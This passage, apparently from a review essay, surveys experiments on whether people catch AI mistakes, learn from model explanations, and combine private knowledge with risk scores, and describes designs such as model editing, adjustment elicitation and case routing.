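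Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not account for all of that difference. Even those who opened a link were usually wrong in these cases, although the links led to real pages that were mostly accurate.

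Readers could catch some of the AI's mistakes without following a link. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People who saw one of these were right 30% of the time, compared with 17% for people who saw a wrong explanation that was consistent. About 70% of them still accepted an answer that the explanation disproved. Laughlin's conditions require listeners to know enough to recognise a solution, but don't cover whether they will make the effort to check.

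Simply citing a source can make an answer more persuasive. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations were no more convincing than one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random, so at least some of them must have noticed that the citations didn't match the answers.

People check an AI's answers more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people without expertise in fact-checking to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two pieces of evidence for each claim were one click away on the same screen. Of the participants, 64% opened every piece of evidence and only three opened none. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

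This result looks much better than those with links, but the tasks were different. Participants here could reply that the claim needed more research, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer. Every participant also had access to the evidence, so there is no comparison with people who lacked it. In early trials, when people only had to decide whether a claim was true, they tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a time limit so that participants would pay attention to the AI. If the evidence is short and clear enough to settle the matter, the AI may help mainly by finding it.

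Explanations reduced checking in this study too. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. However, the groups did not differ significantly in their acceptance of wrong verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses the same experiment, reports that participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

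Mathematics is a good test of the thesis because a worked solution contains everything needed to verify the answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to school arithmetic problems, with errors planted in nine of the ten solutions. Students who read ordinary text found the faulty step 66% of the time, compared with 85% for those who could click through a diagram of the steps and about 80% for those who used either of two other interactive layouts.

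Zhou and colleagues also report that students correctly judged whole solutions right or wrong 73.5% of the time with text and 85.6% with the diagram. Both figures are below the 90% a student would have scored by calling every solution wrong. The paper also prints the same overall test statistic for three different outcomes, which is very unlikely to be correct. In the separate comparisons, students still did better at finding the faulty step with each of the three interactive layouts than with text. So presentation probably affects how well people check a solution, at least when they could have solved the problem themselves.

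Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were right. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

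| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones is as large for the full reasoning as for the two-sided arguments, and it is larger in every group with an explanation than in the group without one. With only about 200 judgements per group, chance could account for most of these gaps. The two-sided arguments did produce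 the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters if wrong answers are especially harmful.

Even in the best groups in this experiment, people judged only 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. The full reasoning contained far more detail than the arithmetic solutions that undergraduates had checked with some success, but these readers lacked the knowledge to use it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people rated a similar model's raw reasoning as harder to follow than summaries of it or reasoning that a program had constructed to be correct.

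People's sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. When Palod and colleagues' participants called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

None of these participants had private information. Participants in an experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang did, and it helped them less when they saw AI reasoning that they couldn't verify. They judged which job applicants a company had hired. For the first 20 applicants, they and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. This rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation,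 16.2 points among those who also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw a long version.

The AI's reasoning could discuss only education and experience, but the decision also depended on personality fit, so participants could not have verified it from the reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawless. They were told this, and they made their own decision about each applicant before seeing the AI's. Those who saw the reasoning still agreed with the AI about 81% of the time, compared with 77% for those who didn't.

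## How much knowledge of the task is enough, and whether explanations can teach it

The students who checked arithmetic solutions knew their task well, but most of the people who judged engineering answers did not. Many users of risk scores fall between these groups. A nurse may know that a fact matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, or may know that it raises the risk but not by how much.

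Chen and colleagues' checks for relevance and mechanism roughly correspond to knowing which facts matter and in which direction each shifts the outcome. To adjust a prediction by Bayes' rule, a person also has to know how strongly a fact is related to the outcome and how much it overlaps with information the model already uses.

### One patient, five states of knowledge

Suppose a hospital patient has 2 points on the 2HELPS2B seizure score, one for an earlier seizure and one for isolated discharges on the EEG. His predicted risk is 27%. His daughter then mentions that he stopped taking his antiseizure tablets a week ago, which the score sheet doesn't cover.

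In this invented example, having stopped the tablets is 2.7 times as common among patients who go on to have a seizure as among those who don't. Part of the reason is that only people with a history of seizures take the tablets, and that history is 1.8 times as common among patients who go on to have a seizure. The score already gives a point for that history. Among patients who have had an earlier seizure, stopping the tablets has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the correct risk for this patient is 36%.

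| What the user knows about stopping the tablets | What the user can do | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Check that the points add up | 27% |
| It affects the risk | Notice that the sheet omits it and ask a neurologist | 27% |
| It raises the risk | Add a cautious half point | 38% |
| Its likelihood ratio among all patients is 2.7 | Add a full point | 50% |
| Its likelihood ratio among patients with an earlier seizure is 1.5 | Multiply the odds by 1.5 | 36% |

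Someone who knows only that the tablets matter has no reason to change the 27% estimate. If stopping the tablets seems as likely to raise the odds by some factor as to lower them by the same factor, the two possibilities cancel out.

Knowing only the direction of an effect is enough to rank patients. If two patients have 2 points each and only one can stay on the monitor, it should be the one who stopped taking the tablets. Knowing the direction may also justify a small adjustment to the estimate. Adding a full point multiplies the odds by 2.7, which improves the estimate only if the true odds ratio is above about 1.65, while adding half a point improves it whenever the ratio is above about 1.3.

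The user who knows the ratio among all patients knows more than the cautious one but does worse. Their estimate of 50% is even further from the correct 36% than the unadjusted 27% was. The judge made the same mistake with the drug problem, and the cautious user avoided it only by not adding much.

How much knowledge a user needs also depends on the decision. If the hospital monitors everyone whose risk is above 20%, all five users make the same correct choice. If the cutoff is 40%, only the user who added the full point gets it wrong.

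People who know whether a factor should raise or lower a prediction can also spot mistakes in a model, as happened with the asthma rule. They probably wouldn't find any this way on this sheet, because its points already had to match neurologists' beliefs.

### People who know more and people who know less

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared a task that people thought they knew something about with one they didn't. In the first, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task.

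Participants judged 32 cases. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw one of four kinds:

- a ranking of the features by importance
- how much each feature contributed to the prediction
- similar past cases
- changes to the case that would have reversed the prediction

Wang and Yin tested whether each kind of explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when they should. According to *Are Explanations Helpful?*, many of the explanations did none of these things on the forest task. On the reoffending task, showing each feature's contribution did more of these things. Describing what would have reversed the prediction did not seem to improve people's judgement of when to trust the model, even though people supposedly explain decisions in a similar way.

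*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer version of the work, covers three experiments and adds a comparison between models of different complexity. It reports the same pattern, and on the more familiar task the contributions helped even when the model was complex. This is a small point against Rudin, because the people who benefited were reading a post-hoc explanation of a model they couldn't have followed.

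Differences in task knowledge plausibly explain why contributions succeeded. A ranking shows only which features are relevant to the model's predictions, while a contribution also shows the direction and size of a feature's effect. Someone with opinions about crime can compare all of this with what they believe, but someone with no opinion about how soil or altitude affects spruce has nothing to compare it with.

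But the experiment's two tasks differ in more than familiarity. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who feel they know about crime may be wrong about it. Chen and colleagues' income experiment varied knowledge more cleanly by keeping the task the same and hiding the names of the features, though it couldn't measure accuracy.

Professionals also vary in how well they know a particular task. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, studied doctors who did not specialise in reading X-rays. Such doctors seem likely to benefit, since they know enough medicine to follow an explanation but might not have found the answer alone. However, the benefit came from correct advice, so a doctor who followed it without thinking would also have benefited.

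Wrong explanations are a better test of whether people can judge what they read. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help and researchers deliberately made some of the explanations wrong or misleading. Those explanations made people less accurate, and non-experts' accuracy fell most. So people who know less about a task can gain from good explanations but are more easily harmed by bad ones. A partial warning can also harm them, as it did the less experienced participants who priced houses.

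Experts may instead give good advice too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did, or ignore a model entirely, as one experienced participant in the house-price study did. The radiologists also failed to account for evidence they shared with the AI, so even experts may lack the last kind of knowledge in the table.

### Teaching people why "Chicago" signals a fake

People who lack task knowledge might learn it from the model. Chen and colleagues call this expanding human intuitions, meaning that an explanation of one prediction changes what a person knows before the next case. If this works, it offers a reply to the objection that users must already understand the task, since novices could learn what they need as they go.

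Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half written by online workers who imagined a stay. A simple model that adds up a weight for each word correctly classified 86.3% of the reviews kept out of its training.

Some participants read a list of rules, for example that fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel (a husband, a business trip) while genuine ones describe the bathroom or the location. Others worked through ten reviews, guessing whether each was fake before seeing the true answer, the model's answer and the ten most influential words, coloured green for genuine and red for fake. One group did both, and another had no training. All participants then judged 20 new reviews without help.

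People who had a tutorial got about 60% right. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, those given written rules and those given randomly picked examples. Examples that an algorithm chose so that the important words came up repeatedly did no better than random ones. Two of the 480 participants beat the model on their 20 reviews.

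People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to what they had learned. About three quarters called their tutorial useful. Among those whose tutorial combined rules with examples, 90% did, although that version was no more effective than the others.

A smaller study suggests why people learned so little. Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering students to think aloud as they worked. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern-matching, and one recited that "Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why particular words counted and made up reasons to help themselves remember. Some participants came up with theories much like the written rules, which they had never seen. Another participant decided that real reviewers wouldn't bother to write more than five lines.

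These students had learned which words mattered to the model and in which direction, but not the reason, which is that people who invent a stay have few local details to draw on. Someone who knows the reason can apply it to a review that says "downtown" or "the lake", which memorising one word would not allow. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" could suggest the opposite in a review of a New York hotel, where it might be part of a specific comparison by someone who had really stayed there.

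### Relevance without direction

In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews. Most of these people had help on the screen. One group saw the ten influential words in shades of blue, which showed how important each word was but not whether it suggested a fake. They did not do significantly better than people with no help. Another group saw the words in green and red, and their accuracy rose above 70%. Adding the model's answer, the written rules and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly improve accuracy further.

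Knowing the direction clearly made the difference, but it may not have taught anyone much about reviews. A person can get close to the model's answer by counting red and green words, without reading the review. If people did this, they were working out the model's prediction by hand and adding nothing of their own.

The number of people who beat the model doesn't settle this, because luck could explain nearly all of those cases. With the coloured words, 26 of 320 participants (8.1%) beat it, which Lai and colleagues see as a hopeful sign for complementary performance. But each person judged only 20 reviews. Someone who is right 70% of the time will beat a model that is right 86.3% of the time on about 7% of such sets, if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

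The third experiment, with 480 more people, gives some support to readable models. It compared words highlighted using the simple model with words highlighted using BERT, a neural network that was right on 90.9% of the reviews. People did better with the simple model's highlights, even though that model was less accurate. Training helped with every kind of highlighting. BERT's highlights came from two explanation methods, one of which couldn't show which way a word pushed the prediction, so the methods may explain part of its disadvantage. Still, people trying to learn a task may learn more from a model with clear patterns than from one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

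### Learning only when there is something to work out

People may fail to learn from explanations because they don't need to think about them. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by asking people which of two meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Each fact came up in three different questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with some form of help, and the third without help again to see whether they had learned the fact.

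They measured improvement as a share of the possible gain, so a score of 0.34 means people closed roughly a third of the gap between their earlier accuracy and perfect accuracy.

| Help with the second question | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
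| AI explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

(The last column comes from questions in the same experiment on which people learned only whether their answer was correct.)

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than they learned from being told whether they were right. A repeat of that experiment with new participants confirmed this. The most surprising result is in the second row, where people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's and still learned no more than people without AI help. Gajos and Mamykina had expected that committing first would make people think harder about the explanation.

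Gajos and Mamykina cite a similar result from research on navigation. In a study by Dey and others, people using a map that showed their position found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but those without arrows learned more about the area. When the answer is on the screen, people can act on it without working out how it follows from the other information shown.

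The nutrition experiments show that people can learn from explanations, but the explanations in them were unusually good. They were always true, and they were facts about food rather than about a model. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to them, because its first step assumes that an explanation comes from the model alone. A highlighted word, by contrast, shows what a model relies on, and the reader still has to work out what that implies about reviews.

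The benefit was also uneven among people who saw only explanations. Those who enjoy effortful thinking improved by 0.39 and the rest by 0.26. The final questions came within the same short session, so the study doesn't show how long the learning lasted. None of the participants had special expertise in nutrition. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that experts making more serious decisions might engage more deeply with an AI's reasons even when it also gives a recommendation.

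An explanation may teach more if it starts from what the learner is likely to get wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) examines explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. This method also requires predicting the person's choice, and that prediction can be wrong too.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

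The best evidence that people can learn something new from a model comes from expert chess players. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its neural network for patterns that might represent ideas new to human players, and found positions that illustrated them.

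In the study, four grandmasters first tried to solve some of the positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four improved, though Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the learning failed. Four players are too few to show how often this way of teaching works. Some of the improvement may also have come from realising that these positions called for unusual moves.

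AlphaZero is a black box, so people can evidently learn from a model they can't read. But the researchers first had to extract the ideas, and the grandmasters had to make sense of them. The grandmasters had an advantage over a judge because they could play out a surprising move in their heads. A beginner who saw the same move would probably learn only that AlphaZero had played it, much like the students who memorised "Chicago".

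### Learning a model's mistakes

People who can't yet judge a model may learn its errors along with what it gets right. In the hotel-review tutorials, the model happened to be right about all ten examples, so participants never saw the words it relied on lead to a wrong prediction. Someone trained this way might trust those words too much and wouldn't know when they are misleading.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI whose written explanations were sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations made people perform worse both with the AI and when they later did the task alone. In most studies of this kind, a drop in accuracy could mean that people had stopped trusting the AI. But that can't easily explain why they did worse without it, so these people had probably learned something false.

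*AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises research in which most participants who saw a correct answer with a flawed explanation didn't immediately doubt the answer, but tried to make sense of the explanation. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than errors in text, though people became more suspicious when the picture and the text disagreed. People can easily learn a flawed reason by trying to make sense of it. The students who invented theories about red and green words were also trying to make sense of what they saw, but the model's patterns in that case were mostly sound.

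Feedback may offer some protection. In the August 2026 version of their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues looked at three studies with enough detail to follow participants from one case to the next. Participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. But they were learning whom to trust rather than how to do the task, which would not help someone work out how much weight to give a missing fact.

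Private information is a harder problem for the idea that users can learn as they go. A nurse who works with the seizure score for a year will learn how many points each item gets. If the score is sound, those points show whether each item raises or lowers the risk of a seizure, and by roughly how much. But the score gives no points for stopping antiseizure tablets, so the nurse cannot learn from using it how much that changes the risk.

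The nurse would have to learn it from medicine or from outcomes, and learning from outcomes is slow. In the invented example, the correct risk was 36%, and the user who ignored the overlap put it at 50%. To tell those two figures apart with the reliability researchers usually want, the nurse would need to follow up roughly 90 patients who had the same two points and had also stopped their tablets, which may be more than one nurse meets in a career.

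## Designs that ask less of the user

A hospital's records may include enough cases to show what one nurse can't learn from experience. Several research teams have designed systems in which someone other than the user supplies part of the understanding needed to adjust a prediction well.

### Asking only for the adjustment

A planner who forecasts sales has to weigh the facts the algorithm already uses as well as the ones it lacks. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong argue in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* that planners should weigh only the facts it lacks. They ask planners how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for those facts, then feed the answer into the algorithm as another input.

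The benefit comes from removing random error. Suppose that the facts an algorithm lacks should typically move its forecast by 10 units up or down, so that leaving them out costs an average squared error of 100. When the planner makes a full forecast, the planner's handling of the public facts varies at random by 10 units and the handling of the private ones by 5. An analyst with past forecasts and outcomes can work out how much weight the planner's departures from the algorithm deserve. If $s^2$ is the variance of the correct adjustments and $n^2$ the variance of the planner's random errors, the best weight is $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$, and the squared error that remains is

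$$\frac{s^2\,n^2}{s^2+n^2}.$$

If the planner gives a full forecast, $n^2$ is 100 + 25 = 125, the weight is 0.44 and the remaining error is 56. With only the adjustment, $n^2$ is 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the error falls to 20.

Only random errors matter here. If the planner always overrates last month's sales in the same way, the analyst can detect the pattern and subtract it. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the two questions work equally well when people are perfectly consistent. The advantage also shrinks when people handle their private facts badly. If the error in handling those facts were 20 units instead of 5, the remaining errors would be 83 and 80. The researchers' experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

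With this design, users don't have to weigh the public facts or decide how much to trust themselves. People judge their own reliability poorly when they give their own guess the same weight every time, as they do in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Users still need to know which facts the algorithm lacks and roughly how much those facts matter. The analyst needs a record of past adjustments and what happened afterwards. The analyst could then even correct a judge who counts a drug problem twice, by noticing that defendants whose risk the judge raised to 43% were later arrested 23% of the time.

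Nurses answer a similar question when they use the Danish early warning score that lets them add or subtract points, but the hospital uses their answer without correcting it. Correction also has a drawback. If the analyst gives every adjustment a weight of 0.8, a planner who adjusts the forecast after hearing that the largest customer has gone bankrupt will have only four fifths of the adjustment applied, when all of it should be. The analyst could avoid this by asking how sure the planner is, or what the planner learned, but would then need enough past cases of each kind.

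### Letting doctors edit the model

Other designs build people's knowledge into the model before anyone uses it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing models that add up a separate risk curve for each feature, like the pneumonia model that learned the asthma pattern. A doctor can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or delete it. The program then recalculates the model's accuracy, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects, and logs the edit so that anyone can reverse it.

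A doctor and several researchers used it on that pneumonia model and deleted the effect of asthma. They also found that the predicted risk dropped after age 100 to the level of patients about 30 years younger, so they raised it to match patients slightly under 100. This change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and added two wrong predictions. Those two errors are weak evidence against the edit, because they come from the same records as the curve. Very old patients may really be hardier, but the team didn't want to risk denying them care without better evidence.

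A doctor who edits the model can therefore protect every later user from a dangerous pattern, and a nurse who uses the edited model doesn't have to notice how the original handled asthma. But doctors can edit only the curves that exist. If the model has no curve for blood thinners, editing doesn't help a nurse whose patient mentions them.

Some edits also make that nurse's job harder. When the same team edited a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor deliberately set the risk high for children with very low blood pressure readings, although the lowest readings were probably measurement errors. This was sensible for an alarm system, because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm. However, the edited figure now includes the doctor's caution as well as the child's estimated risk, and a user who multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio may then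 add more caution.

People with similar knowledge can also make different edits. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment, which predicted that applicants with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of them thought this made sense, because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One reasoned that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another of the five would not change it without asking finance experts. Wang and colleagues warn that, despite their safeguards, users could still introduce bias or fit the model to chance patterns in the data.

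### Letting the data choose the replacement

*Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) gives the expert less power. The expert can reject a rule and name the feature that makes it irrelevant, and a program then searches the data for the best replacement without that feature. Yang's rules have no order, so removing one does not change how people should read the others. This avoids the problem with the stroke list, where every line implicitly depends on the lines above it.

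Yang tried this with one expert at a Dutch hospital, using a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will return within seven days of leaving. The expert rejected two of its five rules:

| Rejected rule | Patients who returned | Replacement | Patients who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets measured at least twice on the first day, low urea, one particular specialty | 1.9% of 3,922 | White blood cells measured at least twice on the first day, same other conditions | 1.9% of 3,958 |
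| High white blood cell count on the last day | 16.2% of 464 | No result on the last day for CRP, a sign of inflammation | 3.0% of 839 |

The model's AUC stayed at about 0.70 both times, which Yang presents as a success because acting on the expert's objections did not make the predictions worse. The replacements are less encouraging. In the first, the program swapped one blood test for another that doctors probably order at the same time, so it kept almost the same pattern. In the second, it dropped a rule about a possible sign of infection and added one about whether anyone had ordered a test. Doctors may skip that test for patients who already look well, in which case the new rule partly repeats their own judgement.

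Experts need only know that a feature is irrelevant, because the data supply the direction and size of every effect. This asks less of them, but it works only when the effects in the data are right. If a doctor excluded asthma from a pneumonia model, the model might learn a rule about inhalers instead.

A less demanding option is to let users choose among models that already predict equally well. One of Wang and colleagues' data scientists trained several models with different settings and kept the accurate ones whose curves ran in the expected direction. Choosing this way should reduce accuracy little or not at all, and the user needs to know only the direction of an effect, not its size. It fails if every candidate has learned the same bad pattern. The evidence is thin, because this was one professional's description of an existing habit, and no one tested whether lay users choose well.

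### Feedback that repeats the training data

All of these methods show people what the model has learned before asking for their opinion. People may then repeat the model's own conclusion, which the program treats as new evidence, so double counting occurs again, this time in the model.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) reports an experiment on this problem. A program with only 500 reviews to learn from had to predict the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in their reviews. Students and researchers used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to be useful. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's estimates for the other 22.

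The program gave the word "best" an 89% chance of being useful, and people who saw that figure put it at 90% on average. If the program treats their 90% as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds of 8.1 by 9 and becomes about 99% sure, although people have told it almost nothing. The researchers instead assumed that people had started from the displayed figure, and divided it out:

$$\text{new evidence}=\frac{\text{odds the person gives}}{\text{odds the program showed}}.$$

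The ratio of the odds is about 1.1 for "best". For "recommend", the program showed 16% and people answered 74%, so the ratio is about 15. People knew something about "recommend" that was not evident from 500 reviews.

Without feedback, the program's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Raw feedback from people who had seen the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and the correction reduced it to 1.705. The correction improved the result for all 22 people. However, it may remove too much, because it left almost no correlation between the feedback and the program's estimates. People who never saw the estimates also agreed with them to some extent, presumably because both were right about some words.

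Users of such a system don't have to separate their own knowledge from what they learned from the screen. Instead, the designer must predict how people will respond to the screen, and in this case assumed that they update their beliefs rationally. A simpler precaution would be to ask doctors to draw the curve they expect before they see the model's curve.

### Choosing which facts to show

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes an algorithm that reads the whole file for each case and picks out a few facts for the user, who then decides without seeing a prediction. The facts are entries in the file, so the user can check them, which isn't always possible with a written summary.

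How well this works depends on how people interpret the selection. For example, an algorithm might have room to show only one of two yes-or-no facts. It shows the first if the two match and the second if they differ. A reader who knows this rule and sees that the first fact is "yes" can infer that the second is "yes" too. Guo and Spiess call such a reader sophisticated. A naive reader infers nothing from which fact is shown and has to guess the other.

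Guo and Spiess prove that a selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive ones by any amount, and that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is computationally intractable in general. For naive readers, an algorithm can simply try every small set of facts. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, who are probably also more common.

They tested the idea with simulated readers and survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Each reader saw some of a home's 43 features and had to estimate the rest, along with the home's value. In these results, 0 is perfect and 1 is the error of a reader who sees nothing:

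| Features shown | Same features for every home | Features chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Showing ten well-chosen features led to better estimates than showing all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related features can push a reader's estimate in the wrong direction, so leaving them out helps. But the algorithm chose the features using each home's actual value. If a home was worth more than its features suggested, the algorithm could show only those that pointed to a higher value. An appraiser's software wouldn't have the actual value in advance, so the figures in the right-hand column probably greatly overstate how well this would work in practice.

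Guo and Spiess prove that a sophisticated reader with private information does at least as well on average as one without it, whatever the selection rule. A designer who doesn't know what the reader knows can therefore plan for a reader with no private information, and average performance will be no worse than planned. The proof doesn't extend to naive readers, for whom Guo and Spiess recommend designing. It also assumes that the reader combines everything correctly, so it doesn't show whether a nurse will use a private fact well.

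Highlighting saves the user from searching a long file. It could also reduce the overload that apparently made people miss the odd bathrooms in the apartment experiments. But users have to do more with highlighted facts than with a risk score, because they must combine the facts in their heads, and formulas often did this better in Meehl's comparisons. The designer also has to know what readers will assume about everything left out.

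### Measuring what each party adds

Before choosing any of these designs, an organisation might want to know whether its staff have useful information that the model lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define a way to measure it. Let $R$ be the best average result that a perfectly rational decision-maker could achieve with given information. If $D$ stands for the model's predictions and $V$ for the staff's judgements, the staff add

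$$R(D \text{ and } V)-R(D).$$

An analyst can estimate this by training one program to predict past outcomes from the model's predictions alone and another to predict them from both. Swapping $D$ and $V$ gives the value the model adds to the staff.

On a set of videos, some of them fakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the achievable value and people's judgements about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions themselves. The method also identified clues that people neglected. For example, people would have gained more than the AI from paying attention to flickering faces, which an organisation could teach its staff to do.

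Guo and colleagues also used the measure to design an explanation. They asked 421 people to price houses from six features, two of which had meaningless names and rescaled values. One model used all six features, and another, about equally accurate, used only the four that people could understand. Some participants saw highlights on the features that gave the model information people tended to miss. The six-feature model's advice reduced people's average error by 6.9 percentage points when they saw these highlights, 5.9 when they saw only each feature's contribution, and 6.0 when they saw no explanation.

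This is one of the few explanations to beat a plain prediction, and the result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem. The highlights came partly from other people's guesses and from true prices, so they contained evidence from outside the model. However, the researchers created the advantage by hiding the meaning of two features, and the model, not the person, had the extra information. With the four-feature model, people who saw highlights improved by 5.3 points, less than the overall average of 6.0 for that model.

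Users don't have to do anything new for this measure. The analyst needs records of what people decided and what happened afterward. The result describes how useful people's information is on average, so a nurse can't use it to decide whether a particular fact the model lacks is worth one point or six.

### Dividing the cases

If people add value only in certain cases, an organisation can send them those cases and use the model alone for the rest. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that no available algorithm can tell apart, then check whether the expert's opinion still correlates with the outcome within each group. If it does, the expert has information that the algorithms lack, and only then does a simple formula add the opinion to the prediction.

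They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms and three radiologists, who had to say whether part of a lung had collapsed. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But for 148 patients, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, and the published rates imply that 42 of these patients did not have one. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42.

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group, which is 29.6% of the patients. That is true on their measure, a correlation that is zero for anyone who answers "yes" every time. The radiologists look less impressive when mistakes are counted. The first radiologist also missed 17 of the 106 patients who did have a collapsed lung, and so made 41 mistakes in total, compared with the algorithms' 42. The second made 51 and the third 41. Simply handing these patients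 over to a radiologist would have achieved very little.

Using the radiologist's opinion as evidence works better. In this group, 72% of patients had the condition, compared with 79% of those for whom the first radiologist said "yes" and 49% of those for whom the radiologist said "no". A hospital with these records could adjust the risk by the right amount even if the radiologist had no idea how much a "no" should lower it. Radiologists wouldn't have to understand the algorithms or judge how much their own evidence overlapped with the algorithms' evidence, which the radiologists in the earlier experiment failed to do. The hospital would need more than 148 past opinions with reliable outcomes.

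The same work considers doctors who ignore a score whenever they choose. One might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure and another for patients over 65, so the best score for the remaining patients differs from doctor to doctor. Alur and colleagues prove that a single score can be nearly the best for all of them if when each doctor ignores it is a simple function of facts in the record. The proof doesn't cover a nurse who overrides a score because of something a patient has just said.

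Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, divide cases by how confident the AI is. In their fact-checking experiment, mentioned earlier, 1,501 people judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, with a link to a web search and an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. When the AI put that chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better to copy it. From these results, Agarwal and colleagues worked out how accurate different arrangements would be:

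| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
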